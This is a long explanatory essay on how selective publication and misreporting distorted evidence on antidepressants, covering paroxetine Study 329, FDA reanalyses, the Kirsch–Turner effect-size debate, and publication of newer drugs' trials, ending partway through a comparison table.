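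In May 2003, GSK gave Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA, a briefing paper with data from nine paediatric studies. GSK hoped to extend paroxetine's licence to children with obsessive compulsive disorder and social anxiety. The paper described the drug as generally well tolerated and listed emotional lability as a possible side effect. The paroxetine groups had 20 reports under that term, including 12 of suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts and three of self-mutilation. The placebo groups had eight, including four of suicidal thoughts or behaviour and one of self-mutilation.

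The MHRA asked for the full data and received them within a week. It calculated that the rate of suicidal thinking and behaviour was 3.4% with paroxetine and 1.2% with placebo, and found no evidence that the drug relieved depression in children. On 10 June, the agency advised doctors not to prescribe paroxetine to anyone under 18. The FDA gave similar advice nine days later.

GSK denied withholding data and said the increased risk had appeared only when it analysed all nine studies together. The MHRA agreed that the risk was apparent only in the combined data. This is plausible because these events are rare. But doctors and outside researchers couldn't have combined the trials, because most were unpublished.

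In a 2004 *Lancet* review, Whittington and colleagues compared published and unpublished trials of several SSRIs in childhood depression. According to McGauran and colleagues, the published data suggested that the benefits of some of these drugs outweighed the risks. Once the reviewers added the unpublished data, the balance looked potentially unfavourable for every SSRI they investigated except fluoxetine. Selective publication had therefore affected the decision whether to give a child one of these drugs at all, as well as the apparent size of the benefit.

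The FDA also combined the paediatric trials, including those of antidepressants other than SSRIs. Because companies had classified suicidal events inconsistently, the agency had experts at Columbia University reclassify them without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Across 24 short-term trials with more than 4,400 patients, about 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. No patient died by suicide. In 2004, the FDA required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults aged 18 to 24.

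Doctors still disagree about what the warning implies for treatment. Pies and Dawson (2026) argue in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that the evidence points to a protective effect in adult cohorts and no increase in completed suicide among younger people. The FDA's analysis found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour but had no deaths to compare, so the two findings are compatible. Cohort studies can include enough patients to measure suicide itself, but they aren't randomised, so patients who take antidepressants may differ from those who don't.

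The case for fluoxetine as the exception has weakened. *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents* reports results from a later meta-analysis by Cipriani's group, with 5,260 patients aged 9 to 18. Fluoxetine's effect size was 0.51 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.99). The estimates for sertraline (0.23), citalopram (0.18) and paroxetine (0.16) were smaller, and their intervals included zero. All these intervals are wide and overlap, so they don't establish that fluoxetine works better than the other drugs. Plöderl goes further in *Necessary but still unacknowledged lessons from pediatric fluoxetine trials*, arguing that fluoxetine is now clinically equivalent to placebo in children. He discusses possible reasons the drug once looked better, including reporting bias and outcome switching.

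### The company's documents and the New York lawsuit

SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GSK in 2000, had known for years that paroxetine had failed in trials in adolescents. An internal position paper from October 1998 discussed Study 329 and Study 377, a 12-week trial in 274 adolescents. Study 329 had not reached statistical significance on its primary outcomes, though the paper noted trends in the drug's favour. In Study 377, paroxetine had done no better than placebo, and many patients in the placebo group had improved.

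The company decided to publish Study 329 but not Study 377, and to submit neither to regulators, because it thought the results too weak to support a label change. According to the memo, stating on the label that efficacy had not been demonstrated would be "commercially unacceptable". The memo leaked during a lawsuit, and the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* published it in March 2004. A GSK spokesperson replied that the memo's conclusion was inappropriate and that the company had met all its obligations to submit safety data.

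In June 2004, New York State's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK, alleging that it had published favourable information on paroxetine in children while concealing negative results on safety and efficacy. GSK denied wrongdoing and settled in August for $2.5 million. It also agreed to post its paediatric paroxetine data online and to set up a register with summaries of its trials.

The settlement gave researchers a source besides the FDA's files. In *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) used the company's postings to compile data from its published and unpublished paroxetine trials, including trials it had not submitted for the drug's first approval.

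### What Study 329 measured

Study 329 compared paroxetine with placebo and with imipramine, an older antidepressant. Investigators at 12 centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 adolescents aged 12 to 18 between 1994 and 1997 and treated them for eight weeks. All patients also had a weekly 45-minute session of supportive psychotherapy, which may have helped the placebo group improve.

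The protocol's two primary outcomes were the change in the total Hamilton score and the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. There were six secondary outcomes. The company had planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference on the Hamilton scale, which it regarded as large enough to matter to patients.

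Martin Keller of Brown University, the first author, and 21 co-authors published the results in July 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*. They concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for major depression in adolescents. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced all the drafts from a summary of the drug manufacturer's study report, with limited input from the named authors. The authors have denied that the article was ghostwritten.

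In 2013, a group of researchers began a campaign to correct misreported trials and asked GSK whether it would publish a new account of Study 329. GSK gave no sign that it would, so Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial themselves. They used the clinical study report, individual patient data and about 77,000 pages of case report forms, the investigators' records of what happened to each patient. They followed the protocol where the 2001 article had departed from it.

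Hamilton scores fell by an average of 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with placebo (P = 0.20). Neither drug was significantly better than placebo on any primary or secondary outcome in the protocol. The favourable results in the article came from four outcomes that were not in the protocol. The clinical study report contained comparisons on 28 outcomes, and the article listed eight, including those four.

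According to the study report, the company included the four outcomes in an analysis plan it drew up about two months before learning which patients had taken which treatment. If so, the company could not have chosen them for their results. But Le Noury's group found no such plan in the report and no document from the time confirming it, despite asking GSK repeatedly. They also found that the original analysis had skipped a test required by the protocol, which called for comparing all three groups first and comparing pairs only if the first result was significant. The article reported only comparisons of each drug with placebo.

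Le Noury and colleagues called paroxetine "ineffective", which is a little stronger than the data allow. The drug's advantage over placebo was 1.6 points, and the reported intervals for the two groups imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.7 to 3.9. That almost rules out the four-point benefit the company had been looking for, but not a benefit of 2.5 points, about the average for adults in the FDA data. The trial still failed to show that paroxetine works in adolescents, so the 2001 conclusion was unsupported.

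### How the suicidal events were reported

In Study 329, 11 of the 93 patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with five on imipramine and two on placebo. The investigators counted an event as serious if it put the patient in hospital, involved a suicidal gesture or seemed serious to the treating doctor. Five of those 11 patients were recorded under "emotional lability", which included suicidal thoughts and gestures, as was one patient on placebo.

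The grouping of events can affect how strong the evidence looks. In groups of this size, a difference of 11 to 2 has a P value of about 0.02, while a difference of 5 to 1 has one of about 0.2, so a reader who looked at emotional lability alone might have put the difference down to chance. Neither comparison was planned, so the P values are only a rough guide.

The 2001 article gave the numbers of serious events but dismissed most of them as unrelated to treatment. In July 1999, a company scientist had written in a draft that worsening depression, emotional lability, headache and hostility were considered related or possibly related to treatment. In the published version, the treating investigator considered only one patient's headache to be related to paroxetine. A blinded investigator's judgement can be useful in a single case, but it is a poor reason for setting aside an excess of events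 in one randomised group, because trials include a placebo group to measure such an excess.

The reanalysis found clinically significant increases in suicidal thoughts and behaviour and in other serious adverse events with paroxetine, and in heart problems with imipramine. The tables in a clinical study report use the terms the company chose, so the researchers checked the classification of events against the original case report forms. They had these forms for 34% of the participants, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting*. The forms let them reclassify events that they thought had been given too mild a label, such as "mood lability" for what they judged to be suicidality.

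Reclassification also depends partly on judgement. Some of the researchers had criticised the trial for years, and they acknowledged that readers might suspect them of bias. They made the data available so that others could repeat the work.

### The replies and the article's status

GSK told the researchers that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". Keller and his co-authors also defended it. They replied that methods for analysing side effects had improved over 15 years, so it was unsurprising that a team could do better with them, and this was not a valid criticism of the original study (Psychiatric News, 2015). They called the label "misreported" "pejorative and wrong". Their point about methods is partly valid for the reclassified events, but it doesn't explain the results on benefit, for which Le Noury's group used the company's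 own protocol from the 1990s.

By then, the article had also been part of a criminal case. In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a wide range of charges and allegations, including that it had unlawfully promoted paroxetine for adolescents and helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article. The Brown Daily Herald (2013) reported that GSK entered its plea without agreeing to the accusations and specifically denied that the study was false and misleading.

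Critics first asked the journal to retract the article in 2003. *The rules of retraction* (Newman, 2010) described two academics who were still trying seven years later. The editors answered that the negative findings were in one of the article's tables and that it had followed the best publication practices of the time. Brown University declined to support a retraction.

The journal took its first formal step on 30 September 2025 by attaching an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of doubts about an article. The notice says only that people have raised concerns and that a review is under way. Peter Doshi, an editor at *The BMJ*, complained in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) that the notice didn't specify the concerns. Other articles had cited the paper 451 times by then.

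Three weeks before the notice, the lawyer George Murgatroyd had sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the case on 24 March 2026 because Murgatroyd had not shown that a journal article counts as a consumer good under the local law he relied on. The ruling did not address whether the article was accurate. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), Murgatroyd was still waiting for the result of the journal's review. Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* reports that he has since sued again, asking that Elsevier attach a corrective notice before it sells access to the article.

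The trial also remains a problem for people who summarise the evidence. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure how older trials with serious data problems affect estimates for adolescents. They described safety reporting in this field as incomplete.

### Side effects in adult trials

Articles on adult trials, including those on reboxetine, have also concealed harms. McGauran and colleagues describe a similar case with quetiapine, a schizophrenia drug. In Study 15, many patients stopped treatment, and patients gained significant weight. The manufacturer, AstraZeneca, did not publish the trial, and at medical meetings in 1999 it presented data suggesting that quetiapine helped patients lose weight.

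A recent comparison for a newer treatment was more reassuring. In *Reporting of side-effects in clinical trials of psilocybin-assisted psychotherapy for psychiatric conditions*, Marinis, Clarke and colleagues (2025) collected 24 trials, with 917 participants, in which patients took psilocybin, the hallucinogenic compound in magic mushrooms, as part of a course of psychotherapy. They compared the side effects in each article with those the investigators had posted in the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and found small inconsistencies but no sign that the articles systematically left side effects out. By contrast, an earlier review of esketamine, another new treatment for depression, had suggested that articles reported fewer side effects than the registry.

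The psilocybin result is based on only ten trials. Of the other 14, five had no registry entry and nine had one without results. Seven of the ten did not report a total number of side effects or of patients affected. Some sources counted events, while others counted patients who had a given event. If one patient has three headaches, the first method gives three and the second gives one, so two accurate reports of the same trial can give different numbers. The sources also differed in length of follow-up and in how common a side effect had to be to be listed.

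Marinis and colleagues also scored the articles against a 21-item checklist for reporting harms. The median article met half of the items, about the same as in earlier reviews of SSRIs and esketamine. All six high-scoring articles were published since 2020. All nine randomised trials had a high risk of bias for side effects, mainly because patients can usually tell whether they have taken a hallucinogen, and this may affect what they report. That bias would affect the side effects recorded in both the registry and the article.

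### Gaps in what regulators knew or disclosed

A comparison with a regulator's files can expose a hidden harm only if the company has told the regulator about it. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004, illustrates this limit. Two articles on Merck's trials of the drug in Alzheimer's disease called it "well tolerated" and gave figures for deaths but no statistical test of them. In April 2001, Merck's own analysis of the two trials combined found a significant increase in deaths. According to McGauran and colleagues, the company neither told the FDA about this analysis nor published it promptly. Researchers learned of it from documents released in lawsuits.

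The FDA did learn that the paroxetine trials had failed, but doctors could not learn this from the label. In October 2002, the agency wrote to GSK, agreeing that Studies 329, 377 and 701 had failed to show that the drug worked in depressed children and adolescents. It also agreed that describing them on the label would not be useful, because even antidepressants known to work often have negative trials. That reasoning is sound for a drug that also has successful trials in the same patients, as most approved antidepressants do in adults. But paroxetine had none in depressed children, and a doctor who searched the journals for evidence that year would have found the 2001 article.

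## What the corrected figures say about whether antidepressants work

Journals exaggerated how well antidepressants work, but the drugs may still have a real benefit. Researchers who agree almost exactly on the FDA's figures have disagreed since 2008 about whether the drugs beat placebo by enough to matter to patients.

Turner and colleagues stressed that each of the 12 drugs was superior to placebo when they pooled its trials, although about half of the trials had not succeeded. In his 2009 interview, Turner explained that pooling adds statistical power. Suppose ten trials with 75 patients per group each find an effect size of 0.25. Each has a P value of about 0.13, so all ten count as failures. The pooled result has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.35, which excludes zero. The 51% success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether antidepressants work.

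### Kirsch's case from the FDA files

In 2002, Irving Kirsch, a psychologist who studies placebo effects, used FDA data to argue that antidepressants add little to a placebo. According to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*, his group's data covered 38 trials of six drugs, with 6,944 patients. The placebo groups improved 82% as much as the drug groups, a difference of less than two points on the Hamilton scale. By the article's count, only 43% of the trials favoured the drug, which presumably means that they had statistically significant results, since Turner found the drugs numerically ahead in almost every trial.

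In *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues (2008) identified 47 trials of the same six drugs. They could find no average scores for four sertraline trials and one citalopram trial, only the FDA's note that the drug had failed. Using only the trials with scores would have overstated how well those two drugs worked, so the researchers dropped both. That left 35 trials of fluoxetine, venlafaxine, nefazodone and paroxetine, with 5,133 patients. Hamilton scores improved by an average of 9.60 points on the drugs and 7.80 on placebo, a difference of 1.80 points (effect size 0.32).

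Those last two figures don't fit together well. The standard deviation was around 8 points, so an effect size of 0.32 should correspond to about 2.6 points. The method of averaging may explain the gap. Kirsch's team averaged the improvement across all the drug groups and, separately, across all the placebo groups, then subtracted one average from the other, so a trial could carry more weight in one average than in the other. For example, if patients in one trial improve by 12 points on the drug and 9 on placebo, and in another by 8 and 5, the drug's advantage is 3 points in both. But if the second trial supplies three-quarters of the drug patients and only half of the placebo patients, the averages are 9 and 7, and the advantage shrinks to 2. The European Psychiatric Association complained in 2012 that Kirsch's calculations had underestimated the drugs' efficacy.

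### The threshold for a benefit that matters

Kirsch's group compared the difference between drug and placebo with the threshold in NICE's 2004 guideline on depression, which counted 3 Hamilton points or an effect size of 0.50 as clinically significant. The drugs fell short of both. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence for prescribing them to anyone but the most severely depressed patients, unless other treatments had failed.

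Nine days later, Turner and Rosenthal, who had helped write the first comparison, replied in the *BMJ* with *Efficacy of antidepressants* (2008). They pointed out that their effect size of 0.31 agreed closely with Kirsch's 0.32, so the dispute was about interpretation. A cut-off of 0.5 turns a continuous measure into a yes or no, so a drug with an effect size of 0.51 counts as useful and one with 0.49 as useless. They also objected that the number came from the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb for a medium effect. Cohen had described his terms as relative, and they doubted that he would have approved of using 0.5 to test whether a drug works.

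If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect size of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen patient on the drug has about a 59% chance of improving more than a randomly chosen patient on placebo. With an effect size of 0.50, the chance is about 64%. It is hard to see why a treatment should become worthwhile somewhere between 59% and 64%.

But objecting to a cut-off doesn't show that an effect size of 0.31 is worthwhile. That depends on how the benefit compares with side effects, cost and the alternatives. Turner and Rosenthal advised doctors to be "circumspect but not dismissive", according to Psychiatric News' *Experts Dispute Report Critical of Antidepressants*.

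NICE's criterion is also inconsistent, because its two versions set different thresholds. With a standard deviation of 8 points, a 3-point difference is an effect size of about 0.38, and an effect size of 0.50 is a 4-point difference. The journals' average effect of 0.41, or about 3.3 points, meets the 3-point threshold but not the 0.50 one. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis pointed out in his sceptical essay of May 2008, *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, that four of the 12 drugs had effect sizes above 0.50 in the journals, but none did in the FDA data. Selective publication would therefore have changed the verdict on those four drugs for anyone who applied the 0.50 cut-off.

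Other sceptics base the threshold on how clinicians rate patients. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* cites research in which clinicians' overall impression was "no change" when patients improved by up to 3 Hamilton points, and puts the assumed threshold between 3 and 7 points. But this evidence concerns how much one patient changes over time, while 1.80 points is a difference between group averages. If a drug gave 15 patients in 100 a noticeable 12 points of extra improvement and the rest none, the average benefit would still be 1.8 points.

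The argument over thresholds has continued. Hieronymus, Jauhar and colleagues (2020), in *One (effect) size does not fit at all*, re-examined the evidence for the cut-off after another review used that cut-off to argue that adults with major depression should not take antidepressants. In July 2026, *Are antidepressants held to a different standard?* defended small average effects, arguing that modest improvements can matter a great deal in chronic or recurrent illness. That is plausible, but trials of six to eight weeks can't show whether the improvement lasts.

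### Larger datasets

Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues (2018) later analyzed far more data in *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, which combined 522 published and unpublished trials with 116,477 participants. All 21 drugs reduced symptoms more than placebo did. Turner and Ioannidis, who had interpreted the 2008 figures very differently, were both co-authors.

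A spokesman for Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists said that the result "finally puts to bed the controversy on antidepressants" and showed that the drugs help most people with depression. But the average difference between drug and placebo in Cipriani's data was only about 2 Hamilton points. In *Statistically Significant Antidepressant-Placebo Differences on Subjective Symptom-Rating Scales*, Hengartner and Plöderl (2018) objected that statistical significance cannot settle the matter when the effect is small and the method may be biased. They were right that the new analysis had not settled the dispute, since hardly any of the dispute had been about whether the difference was zero.

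In a 2022 *BMJ* paper, Stone and colleagues analyzed individual patients' results from the FDA instead of trial averages. Companies had submitted these results between 1979 and 2016, from 73,388 participants in 232 placebo-controlled trials of 22 drugs. The researchers converted scores from other depression scales to the 17-item Hamilton scale. Patients improved by an average of 9.8 points on a drug and 8.0 on placebo, and the estimated difference was 1.75 points (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.86). This is almost exactly Kirsch's figure, so his method of averaging cannot be the main reason the benefit looks small.

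For adults alone, the difference was 1.82 points and the effect size 0.24, lower than Turner's 0.31. Stone's figure may be lower partly because Turner's group included only approved drugs at approved doses, while Stone's dataset also had post-approval trials and trials of drugs the FDA never approved for depression. Turner's conversion from P values may also have contributed, because it tends to overstate the effect size slightly when a company's analysis adjusts for how ill patients were at the start. For patients under 18, the average benefit was 0.71 points.

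Outsiders can check Stone's work only in part. For *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, researchers requested the data but received only counts of patients for each combination of starting and final score, because some of the data is proprietary. They could not tell which trial a patient had been in.

### Whether severely ill patients benefit more

An average could hide a useful benefit for the most severely ill patients. Arifula Khan had used FDA data to study this in 2002. Kirsch and colleagues examined the same question in 2008 and found that the drugs' advantage grew with the average starting score of a trial's patients, passing 0.50 only where that average was above about 28. The advantage grew because the placebo groups improved less as severity increased, while the drug groups improved by about the same amount at every level.

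Nearly all the groups in that analysis had an average starting score of 23 or more, which left a narrow range for finding a trend. Ioannidis identified a more basic weakness, the ecological fallacy. A trial with an average score of 28 might include patients with scores of 17, 27, 32 and 36. Even if trials with higher average scores tend to show larger benefits, the sicker patients within each trial may not benefit more than the others.

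Other researchers have reached different answers, even with the same data. *No role for initial severity on the efficacy of antidepressants* (Fountoulakis, Veroniki and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed Kirsch's dataset and found that the drugs' efficacy did not depend on how severe the depression was at the start. *Guidelines for the pharmacological acute treatment of major depression* reviewed 11 studies that used individual patients' data. Most of them, especially the larger and more recent ones, found a difference between drug and placebo of less than 3 points on the Hamilton scale, even in severe depression.

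Stone's team avoided the ecological fallacy by comparing patients within trials. The drugs' advantage rose by 0.09 points for each extra point of starting severity, from 1.1 points for a patient who began at 16 to 2.5 for one who began near 30. Severity therefore matters, but less than Kirsch found, and even for the sickest patients in the usual range the average advantage is below NICE's 3 points. Patients on placebo also improved more when they started out sicker, which contradicts Kirsch's explanation. Only 8% of participants scored above 28, so his recommendation would have excluded nearly everyone in these trials.

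*Should We Treat Depression with drugs or psychological interventions?*, one reply to Ioannidis, objected that his case rested essentially on Turner's effect size, and that this effect size came mainly from mildly depressed patients and volunteers. The claim about mild depression is hard to reconcile with the FDA data. In Stone's trials, about half of the participants had scores that NICE classes as severe, and fewer than one in seven had mild or no depression.

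### A small benefit for everyone or a large one for some

Stone and colleagues also asked how the benefit was spread across patients. If every patient gained about 1.75 points, the distribution of scores in the drug group would shift slightly but keep its shape, whereas large gains in a minority would change the shape. They fitted finite mixture models, which treat the scores as a blend of several overlapping bell curves and estimate the centre, width and share of each.

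The model that fitted best had three curves. Their centres were the same for drug and placebo, and only the shares differed.

| Type of response | Average improvement | Share on drug | Share on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 16.0 points | 24.5% | 9.6% |
| Non-specific | 8.9 points | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Minimal | 1.7 points | 12.2% | 21.5% |

Multiplying each of these shares by its improvement and adding the results gives about 9.8 points for the drugs and 8.0 for placebo, which matches the average result. The share of patients with a large response was about 15 percentage points higher on the drugs than on placebo, so doctors would have to treat about seven patients with a drug for one more to have a large response. Stone's group concluded that about 15% of participants had a substantial benefit that a placebo would not have given them.

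The 15% is a net figure, because each patient received either the drug or placebo and nobody can know how they would have done on the other. If the drug produced large responses in 20 patients out of 100 and prevented them in five, the difference would also be 15. The figure also depends on the model, because bell curves can fit the scores well without corresponding to distinct kinds of patient. The three-curve pattern did recur, though, when the researchers split the trials at random or looked separately at men, women and children.

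Some researchers have looked for a minority of strong responders by checking whether scores vary more on drugs than on placebo. Under Stone's model, this method would probably miss them, because the standard deviation calculated from the widths of the three curves is about 7.4 points for the drugs and 7.3 for placebo. A uniform gain of 1.75 points would also leave the spread unchanged, so the evidence for a strongly responding minority comes almost entirely from the detailed shape of the curves. That evidence makes a large benefit for some patients plausible but doesn't show who they are.

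### Biases that the FDA data may still contain

Ioannidis thought that even the FDA figures probably overstated the benefit. Kirsch's funnel plot showed larger effects in the small trials, even though the files should have contained every trial. Kirsch's group attributed this to sicker patients in the small trials. Ioannidis suggested that the cause might be investigators' choices, such as which borderline-eligible patients to include or how to fill in missing scores. A few favourable choices raise the average more in a small trial than in a large one.

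He also simulated what happens when regulators approve drugs based on trial results. Suppose a drug has a true effect size of 0.20, companies run five small trials of it in each of 40 countries, and each country's regulator approves it only if the five trials there average at least 0.20. About half the regulators will approve it. If the results of single trials vary around the true effect with a standard deviation of 0.20, the trials in the approving countries will average about 0.27. The trials in the files of approved drugs are a selected group of this kind.

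The design of the trials may also have favoured the drugs. Most trials began with a week or two in which everyone took placebo, and the investigators excluded patients who improved by 20% or more. In theory, this removes people who respond well to placebo, though Ioannidis noted that researchers dispute how much it matters. Three fluoxetine and three sertraline trials allowed investigators to replace patients who had not improved after two weeks.

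The corrected figures may not apply to patients outside the trials. The large American study STAR*D found that typical trials would exclude about 78% of people with major depression. Its patients improved by 3.3 points less on their first antidepressant than patients in Stone's dataset, but STAR*D had no placebo group, so this doesn't show that the drugs themselves worked less well.

### Side effects that reveal who is taking the drug

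Unblinding may also bias the results. Patients in a trial know which side effects to expect, so someone who develops nausea or a dry mouth may guess they are taking the drug. They may then feel more hopeful and report more improvement, and a clinician who makes the same guess may score them more generously. In a 2009 book, Kirsch argued that antidepressants work mainly this way, as placebos with side effects. Comparing FDA files with journal articles cannot test this, because both use the same ratings.

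The bias wouldn't have to be large to matter. Suppose 70% of patients on a drug and 40% of those on placebo believe they are taking the drug, and this belief improves a patient's score by 3 points. That alone would produce a 0.9-point difference between drug and placebo, about half of what Stone's group found.

Stone and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence against unblinding as the main explanation. They expected unblinding to shift the centres of the drug group's curves or add another curve, and neither happened. They also expected drugs that patients can recognise easily, such as trazodone, mirtazapine and bupropion, to have larger effects, but they did not. The second argument is weak because only 121 patients took trazodone, and two of the three drugs with the largest effects were amitriptyline and clomipramine, older antidepressants known for side effects such as dry mouth. Stone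 and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out unblinding, and they had no data on whether patients or clinicians had guessed the treatment.

Drugs with obvious side effects and little benefit are better evidence against Kirsch's explanation. Reboxetine in Eyding's analysis and imipramine in Study 329 both had clear side effects but relieved depression little or no better than placebo. The psychiatrist Daniel Carlat has similarly argued that if noticeable effects were enough, benzodiazepines should relieve depression too, but trials have found that they don't. These examples make it unlikely that side effects account for the whole benefit of antidepressants. Side effects could still account for part of it, and because the average difference from placebo is less than 2 points, even a small contribution would matter.

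Asking patients to guess their treatment at the end of a trial gives ambiguous results, because some may infer from their recovery that they took the drug. Investigators could ask in the first week or two, before most patients improve. They could also use an active placebo, a pill that causes similar side effects but has no known effect on depression.

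## Newer antidepressants and other treatments

The FDA had approved all 12 drugs in Turner's first comparison by 2004, so that comparison can't show whether companies have since become more open about failed trials. For the 2022 update, Turner and colleagues applied the same method to the four antidepressants that the FDA approved between February 2008 and September 2013. The FDA's reviews of these drugs cover 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The agency judged 15 of the trials positive and 15 negative.

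Trials of the newer drugs succeeded at almost the same rate as trials of the older ones, even though the typical newer trial had three times as many patients. Larger trials can detect smaller effects, but the newer drugs also had a smaller average effect, and many of their trials divided the patients among several doses. With 150 patients per group, a common size in these trials, an observed effect has to exceed about 0.23 to be significant. The newer drugs' average effect size in the FDA data was 0.24, so about half of such trials should succeed.

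### Negative trials of the newer drugs

Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive. They also reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) as negative, compared with 11% for the older antidepressants. Turner's group calls it transparent publication when a trial's article agrees with the FDA's verdict. Of the other eight negative trials, six had no article, and two were the desvenlafaxine trials that appeared only in a favourable pooled article.

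The newer drugs' average effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA data. This inflation of 0.05 was half the 0.10 found for the older drugs. Relative inflation fell less, from 32% to about 21%, because the newer drugs' effect size in the FDA data was also smaller. Turner's group did not test whether the fall in inflation could be due to chance.

The odds that a negative trial was published transparently were 6.6 times as high for the newer drugs as for the older ones (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 26.4). The proportion of negative trials published transparently rose about fourfold. The confidence interval is wide, so the true improvement could be modest or very large.

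The 11% is the update's figure of four in 37 older trials; the 2008 figure was three in 36. The researchers seem to have moved one published trial from the positive group to the negative group. Transparent publication rose substantially by either count.

The results differ sharply between the four drugs.

| Drug | FDA approval | Trials | Negative trials | Negative trials reported as negative | Effect size, FDA data | Effect size, journals |
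|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desvenlafaxine | February 2008 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Vilazodone | January 2011 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Levomilnacipran | July 2013 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Almost the same as in journals | Almost the same as in FDA data |
| Vortioxetine | September 2013 | 9 | 4 | 4 | Almost the same as in journals | Almost the same as in FDA data |

For desvenlafaxine and vilazodone, journals reported two of the ten negative trials as negative, which is not clearly better than for the older drugs. For levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, they reported all five negative trials as negative. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from five trials of two drugs. Turner's group pointed out that companies often have a publication strategy, so decisions about trials of the same drug are probably not independent. The five articles may reflect only two companies' decisions. They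 are good evidence that some companies now publish their failures, but weaker evidence that the industry generally does.

Public registration may have helped get trials published. Turner's group listed a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 appeared in a journal in some form, compared with two of the other eight. But the trials without numbers may have been older, so other changes in publishing habits could explain part of the difference.

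### Vilazodone and vortioxetine

Five of the six trials of newer antidepressants that were never published in a journal were of vilazodone. The drug's seven trials included 2,927 patients, of whom 2,050 (70%) were in the five negative trials. In 2011, the year it was approved, two articles on its trials were available, both favourable. The effect size in the journals was 0.12 (75%) higher than in the FDA's data. The median inflation for the older antidepressants was 0.10, so reporting had not improved for this drug.

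A persistent reader could still have learned about the five missing trials from two review articles that Turner's group found. One called the trials "astonishingly unfavorable" and cited the FDA's files, and the other listed them in a section on unpublished trials. Both reviews appeared after the drug's approval, and a doctor who read only articles on single trials would have missed them.

Vortioxetine also had negative results in four of its nine trials. Each of the four had its own article reporting a non-significant result, and three of these articles appeared in 2012 or 2013, around the time of the drug's approval. A journal reader could have seen the same five successes and four failures as the FDA's reviewers. Publishing the failures evidently didn't prevent approval, which weakens any argument that a company has to hide negative trials to get an antidepressant approved.

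### Counting only clearly approved doses

The inflation disappeared when Turner's group used a narrow definition of an approved dose that excluded doses where the drugs' labels were unclear. The average effect size was then 0.33 in both the FDA data and the journals.

This is weak evidence that the journals were accurate, because the narrow definition removes nearly all the negative trials. It keeps only 50 mg of desvenlafaxine, 40 mg of vilazodone, 20 mg of vortioxetine and all the tested doses of levomilnacipran. By Turner's list of doses, only 12 of the 30 trials remain. Eleven were positive, and the twelfth was the negative levomilnacipran trial, which its article reported as negative. The 12 include none of the eight trials that companies left unpublished or reported only in the pooled article, so the analysis could hardly have found any inflation.

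Counting only approved doses leaves out 97 patients who took 40 to 60 mg of vilazodone in one of the negative trials. The FDA also chooses doses partly by how well they did in these same trials, so the approved doses include some that did well only by chance. Still, a doctor who prescribes 40 mg of vilazodone may reasonably care most about trials of exactly that dose.

Luck alone could have a large effect. If three doses of a drug all had a true effect size of 0.24, and a company tested each one in a separate trial with 150 patients per group, the best of the three results would average about 0.34. The rise in the FDA-based figure from 0.24 to 0.33 under the narrow definition could therefore come from luck, a real advantage of the approved doses, or both.

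It would be surprising if desvenlafaxine really worked better at the approved dose of 50 mg than at higher doses. The company tested no dose lower than 50 mg, and four of the five negative trials used 200 or 400 mg. A drug that works at 50 mg should normally work at 200 mg too, although side effects at high doses may have made more patients drop out before they could improve.

### Antidepressants approved since 2013

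The 2022 update ends with drugs approved in 2013 because the FDA had not approved any later ones as a stand-alone treatment for major depression when Turner's group wrote it. More recent approvals were for add-on treatment or related conditions, including esketamine for treatment-resistant depression and brexanolone for postpartum depression. The FDA approved zuranolone for postpartum depression in 2023.

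In August 2022, seven months after the update appeared, the FDA approved a pill that combines dextromethorphan and bupropion for major depression in adults. That drug would probably meet the criteria for a further update. The existing update can't show whether companies have published the failed trials of any of these newer treatments. The earlier review of esketamine compared articles with registry entries, but it covered side effects, and a registry doesn't include the FDA's verdict on whether a trial succeeded.

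### The same comparison for other treatments

Researchers have made similar comparisons for schizophrenia drugs, antidepressants used to treat anxiety disorders, psychotherapy, and new drugs of all kinds. In the table, "full record" means the FDA's data or, for psychotherapy, the published and unpublished trials combined.

| Treatment | Source of the list of trials | Trials | Successful | Unpublished | Unsuccessful trials reported as unsuccessful | Effect size, full record | Effect size, journals |
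|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older antidepressants for depression | FDA reviews | 74 | 51% | 31% | 3 of 36 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Newer antidepressants for depression | FDA reviews | 30 | 50% | 20% | 7 of 15 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
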